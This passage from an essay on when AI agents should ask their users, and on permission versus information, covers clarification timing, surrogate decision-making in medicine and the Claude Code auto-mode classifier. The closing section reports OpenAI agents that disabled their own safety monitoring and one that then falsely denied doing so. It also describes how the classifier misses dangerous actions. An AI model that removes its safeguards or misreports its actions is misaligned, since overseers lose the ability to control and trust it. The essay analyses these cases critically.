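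Better models probably explain more of the drop in interventions among Anthropic's own staff. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and an agent that fails less often needs fewer interventions, however much it knows about its user. The staff may also have become better at using the agent, and Anthropic doesn't separate that effect from the effect of better models.

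Model quality doesn't fully explain the longer stretches of uninterrupted work, however. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches, about one turn in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If better models were the only cause, Anthropic would expect a jump with each new release, but the growth was smooth. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

### The user learns too

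An assistant can also need to consult its user less because she has become better at giving instructions. In Anthropic's later study, a model rated how well each user understood the task on a five-level scale. The agent took about five actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. Part of this gap arose because experts brought different work, but each step up the scale still raised the number of actions per message by about 9% when the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the agent's model were held constant.

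The study suggests that the rate can fall because of what the user knows, although it compares different people and so doesn't show that anyone improved. Progress that comes from knowing one subject doesn't carry over to others. A senior engineer who asks about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner in it. If the sales manager has never organized a conference, her first instructions about one will probably leave more gaps than her instructions about flights.

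Experienced users may interrupt less often per action than newcomers if their turns are longer, even though they interrupt nearly twice as often per turn. Newcomers interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. If newcomers' turns involve five actions and experienced users' turns involve 12, as for the novices and experts in the later study, newcomers would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured experience with the tool in one study and knowledge of the task in the other.

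In the later study, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. They left most of the detail to the assistant, but the rest of the work still depended on choices that were mostly theirs.

### When an answer still helps

If early decisions carry the highest stakes, an answer from the user should lose value as a task goes on. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They took 84 tasks whose instructions left something out, such as the goal (what the user wanted produced) or the input (which data to use). They supplied the missing information at different points in the agent's work and compared the results with runs in which the agent had it from the start or never got it.

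They expected the value of an answer at time t to be limited by how much of the work already depended on the missing information:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of an agent's actions so far that depended on a missing piece of information. If the agent has built most of a report around calendar quarters, learning that the user meant fiscal quarters can help only with the part it hasn't yet written. A goal affects almost every action from the beginning, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use the data.

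The table shows the share of tasks that the models solved at least once in three attempts. The first two columns cover short tasks that use software tools, and the last two cover code repair.

| When the information arrived | Goal, tools | Input, tools | Goal, code | Input, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
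| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On the tool tasks, explaining the goal after 10% of the work helped almost as much as explaining it at the start, but by 30%, three-quarters of the benefit was gone. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway. Their figures for the tool tasks support this only weakly, since providing that information at 30% or later raised the success rate by at most three percentage points.

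They also state that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. Their code-repair results contradict this, because even the latest answers helped considerably. This may be because an agent can usually rewrite code it has just written. The timings were also less distinct in code repair, because some tasks took only one action when the instructions were complete, so all five points fell on that action. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the rises and falls within a column mean little. On a third set of tasks, in a simulated company, the models succeeded so rarely that timing made no clear difference to the goal tasks.

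When the models could ask questions on their own initiative, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of the simulated-company tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Within a single task, an assistant should settle the goal before doing much work, while details can wait a little longer. Asking early in each task doesn't by itself mean the assistant will ask less as the working relationship goes on. If the sales manager hands over a new kind of event every month, an assistant that asks three questions on the first morning of each will still be asking three questions a month years later. The number falls only if what she said about the last event helps with the next.

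### Many agents and one person

Many people now run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents working at the same time at some point each week. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. They call human attention the bottleneck on agents' output.

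Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for people took up 80% of the elapsed time in the Claude sessions studied. If all of that waiting disappeared, the same work would take a fifth of the time. A rival that never asks questions would save only part of that time, because an agent also waits for input when it has finished and its user is away. Hochstein (2026) also points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

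The number of questions can't keep growing with the number of agents, because the user has limited time to answer them. OpenAI's heaviest internal users run more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. If the agents asked two questions per hour of work, and each took three minutes to answer, the user would spend more than six hours a day answering. At some point the agents have to ask less often, even if they haven't learned enough to do so safely.

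*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out how agents should share one person's attention. In its model, each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can either search the records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also ask the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep working or searching while its question waits, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

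An agent with other work to do can do better by asking early. Suppose the person is available half the time and the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, which one search would find. A search carries a penalty of 0.1, while a period of delay, sending a question and getting an answer each carry a penalty of 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails. An agent with one period of other work left should ask at once, because it can work while the person answers. It then needs the person's answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. Asking more can therefore be the better policy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention.

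With several agents, each question also delays the others. Suppose none of them can find its answer in the records and none has other work. Each pair of agents then adds an expected delay cost of

min(w₁, w₂) / a

where w₁ and w₂ are the costs of delaying each agent's task by one period and a is the chance that the person is available. The person should answer the more urgent question first, so the less urgent task does the waiting. If all the tasks are equally urgent, with w at 1 and a at 0.5, sharing the person adds 12 with four agents, or 3 per agent. With 48 agents it adds 2,256, or 47 per agent.

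The cost of asking, which was fixed in the earlier formulas, therefore rises with the number of agents. In those formulas, a 16-fold rise in the cost of asking cancels out a 16-fold rise in stakes. When a user hands over bigger jobs to many agents at once, each question could be worth more to the agent that asks it and also do more harm to the other agents.

An agent can't work this out by looking only at its own task. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer probably isn't there. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B before A, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the other two.

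Wang and colleagues propose a central controller that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In simulations with four tasks, it cut costs by 2.3% compared with a controller that ignored these delays. With 48 tasks, it cut costs by 12.1% and used about five fewer answers from the person. They also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out sets of four purchasing tasks. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the controller had agents search more and ask an average of 3.0 questions per set instead of 4.0. This cut costs by 11.2% on average, though the savings varied widely across only ten sets. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the controller made no difference.

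The model leaves out two things that matter for front-loading. Its agents never guess, so they can't weigh a question against the risk of a mistake. In the model, each answer also helps only one task. If ten of the sales manager's agents are planning parts of the same conference, one answer about the dates could help them all, so she should probably hear that question first.

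## Asking for permission rather than information

The sixth premise is that information is the only reason to ask. Suppose a caterer sends a contract to the assistant planning the sales manager's conference. The assistant is 99% sure that the manager would sign it. If it signed and was wrong, canceling would lose her $300, so asking her first would save her about $3 on average. Reading the question would take time worth $5 to her. By the test in the first premise, the assistant should sign without asking, but she would probably still expect it to ask.

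One reason to ask is authority. The caterer needs the company's agreement, and even a good forecast that the sales manager would agree doesn't provide it. Another is accountability. Suppose the assistant is equally sure that she will let a temporary worker go at the end of the month, and sends the notice itself. This saves her a minute, but the worker loses his job without any person having decided that he should, so nobody can tell him why they decided it.

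Asking also gives her a chance to reconsider. She may have spent weeks intending to dismiss him, then change her mind with the letter in front of her. We could count this as information, since the assistant learns what she decides after thinking it over. Authority and accountability are harder to count as information, because they would be missing if the assistant didn't ask, even if it predicted her decisions perfectly.

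We could still put a dollar value on them. If being asked about a contract is worth $20 to her, the question gains $23 in total and is worth her time. Unlike the $3, the $20 doesn't shrink as the assistant learns. An assistant with nothing left to learn, like the machine in the argument about fully updated deference, would still have this reason to ask.

### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

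People in medicine have long debated whether predicting someone's choice can replace asking them. When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, a relative or someone the patient has named often decides instead. Doctors ask this surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

Surrogates are often wrong about what patients would choose. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates separately answered questions about imagined illnesses. The surrogates predicted 68% of the patients' choices correctly. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that, in the same review, they got 79% right when the question concerned the patient's current health and 58% right when it concerned dementia.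 *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a similar overall result, a median of 71% across studies of dementia and conditions like it.

The 2006 review found no improvement from discussing the patient's wishes beforehand, although two small studies from the 1990s did. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites research in which such discussions seemed only to make surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. Such overconfidence would be a bad sign for front-loading, but the comparison is limited because most couples have discussed ventilators far less often than the sales manager has discussed hotels.

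Predictions can also be highly accurate overall but miss the cases that matter most, the refusals. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but they identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. Predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time and missed all five. An assistant that correctly predicts 99% of its user's approvals could likewise miss every refusal.

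### Computer predictors and the objection from autonomy

A simple rule can be as accurate as the surrogates. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. This rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% in the same scenarios, which were easier than average. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether someone would want to be resuscitated. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the people's partners.

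Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more ambitious plan. They would train a language model on a patient's own emails, health records and interview answers, and use it to predict what the patient would want. They haven't finished a detailed prototype, but they point to a study that interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each one. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would get 68% right.

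Such a predictor could help patients who have no surrogate and make deciding less stressful for relatives. Critics reply that it would need access to private messages, that people present a polished version of themselves on social media, and that relatives may feel unable to contradict a computer. Earp and colleagues answer that its use should be optional, that patients should choose which data it may use, and that people should remain responsible for the decision.

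Better predictions wouldn't resolve the objection from autonomy. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should follow that decision. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than delivering the "right" treatment. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) summarizes his view, it also matters that the patient takes part in the decision.

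Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, rank a choice the patient made in advance above even a very accurate prediction. Many such choices are in advance directives, written instructions for when the patient can't decide. One reason they give is that a patient's own statement is more direct evidence than an inference from data. Their other reason would hold even if the prediction were perfect. They quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". On this view, a patient who signs a directive makes a decision, as the sales manager does when she signs a contract, and doctors shouldn't treat it merely as a clue to what the patient likes.

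Earp and colleagues reply that a patient who can't decide has already lost the chance to take part, and the usual alternative is a relative's guess. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), a survey of German physicians, argues that if autonomy means making the decision oneself, leaving it to relatives doesn't respect autonomy either. If autonomy means that the decision fits the patient's values, a more accurate predictor could help. Funer and Hempeler would rather get more people to write directives, but decades of effort have had limited success.

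The two sides come closest to agreeing on a proposal to have the predictor draft a directive while the patient can still correct and approve it. Once approved, the directive would be the patient's own decision rather than a prediction of it.

A gap between knowing a patient's values and having their permission remains in another part of Earp and colleagues' plan. They want the predictor to look for treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused them. Their example is someone whose morbid fear of needles kept them from accepting intravenous drugs. Doctors who followed the predictor would give the drugs, but if the patient were awake and able to decide, doctors would be expected to respect the refusal.

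People who decide for others also care about who decides. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of such a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made.

I find the objection from autonomy stronger for assistants than for medicine.

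 Earp and colleagues propose their predictor only for patients who can't decide, whereas the sales manager is awake and can answer a message.

### Permission given in advance

Approval requests can become rare too, if the principal grants permission for a whole class of actions. The sales manager might tell her assistant to book any refundable fare under $800 without asking. If 90 of her 100 flights a year qualify, approval requests immediately fall from 100 a year to 10, although the assistant knows no more about her taste in flights than before. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested a medical version in 2007, in which patients would state in advance whether they wanted a surrogate or the computer to decide for them.

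This is delegation, and learning contributes to it only indirectly, because she will probably give wider permission to an assistant that has guessed well so far. But the assistant can stop asking only when she says so, and she might never say so for dismissals. If she gives a standing permission, she keeps her authority, since she can withdraw the permission, and she still answers for what the assistant does, but she gives up the chance to reconsider each case.

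She also has to describe the class in advance. Funer and Hempeler note that advance directives are often vague or don't fit the decision at hand. An $800 limit can have the same problem, since it leaves unclear whether a fare counts as refundable if the airline refunds it only as credit. If her work changes, more decisions will fall outside the permission and the requests will increase again.

### Claude Code's auto mode

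Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the agent's approval requests under the older default settings. The result, which it calls approval fatigue, is that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users had already given the agent standing permissions, some broad enough to let it run almost anything.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would use it from August 14. It sorts actions as follows:

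1. The agent may read and search files freely, and do anything that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. It may change files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later.
3. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks everything else and blocks what looks dangerous or unauthorized.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

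The classifier first makes a quick check, then reasons more carefully about anything the quick check flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true share of dangerous actions that get through could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, because it had found what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

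People did much worse in a later test, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, someone who approves requests after they've stopped reading them gives the agent formal permission without making much of a decision.

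Users pay more attention to some requests than others. They rejected only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections were probably requests for changes. Even so, asking about a few important choices seems to get more considered answers than asking about every step.

Some decisions in auto mode still go back to the user. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approvals. The classifier is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

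Auto mode therefore reduces approval requests without learning the user's tastes over months. But some users may not have chosen to delegate, because anyone who never changes the settings gets auto mode after a notice. That is weaker permission than the sales manager's instruction about fares.

### What the user wants and what the user has authorized

An agent can also claim permission that nobody gave it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI reported that October. In one, an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, and treated this as a reason to stop the alerts. In the other, an agent moving a program removed its monitoring to match an existing version, then told the user that it hadn't. Both agents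 had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The second agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had described a month earlier as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope".

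If the agents were simply overzealous, knowing their users better might not have helped. The second user presumably wanted the program to match the existing version, but that doesn't show the user wanted the monitoring gone or had the authority to remove a safeguard that protected the whole company. Similarly, the sales manager's assistant may know that she would love to fly business class to Tokyo, but if company policy requires the finance department to approve the fare, the assistant still has to ask that department.

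The false denial is a separate problem for delegation. The sales manager can leave routine bookings to her assistant because she can check what it did and withdraw her permission if she disapproves. If it gives her a false account, she may not withdraw permission when she otherwise would have.
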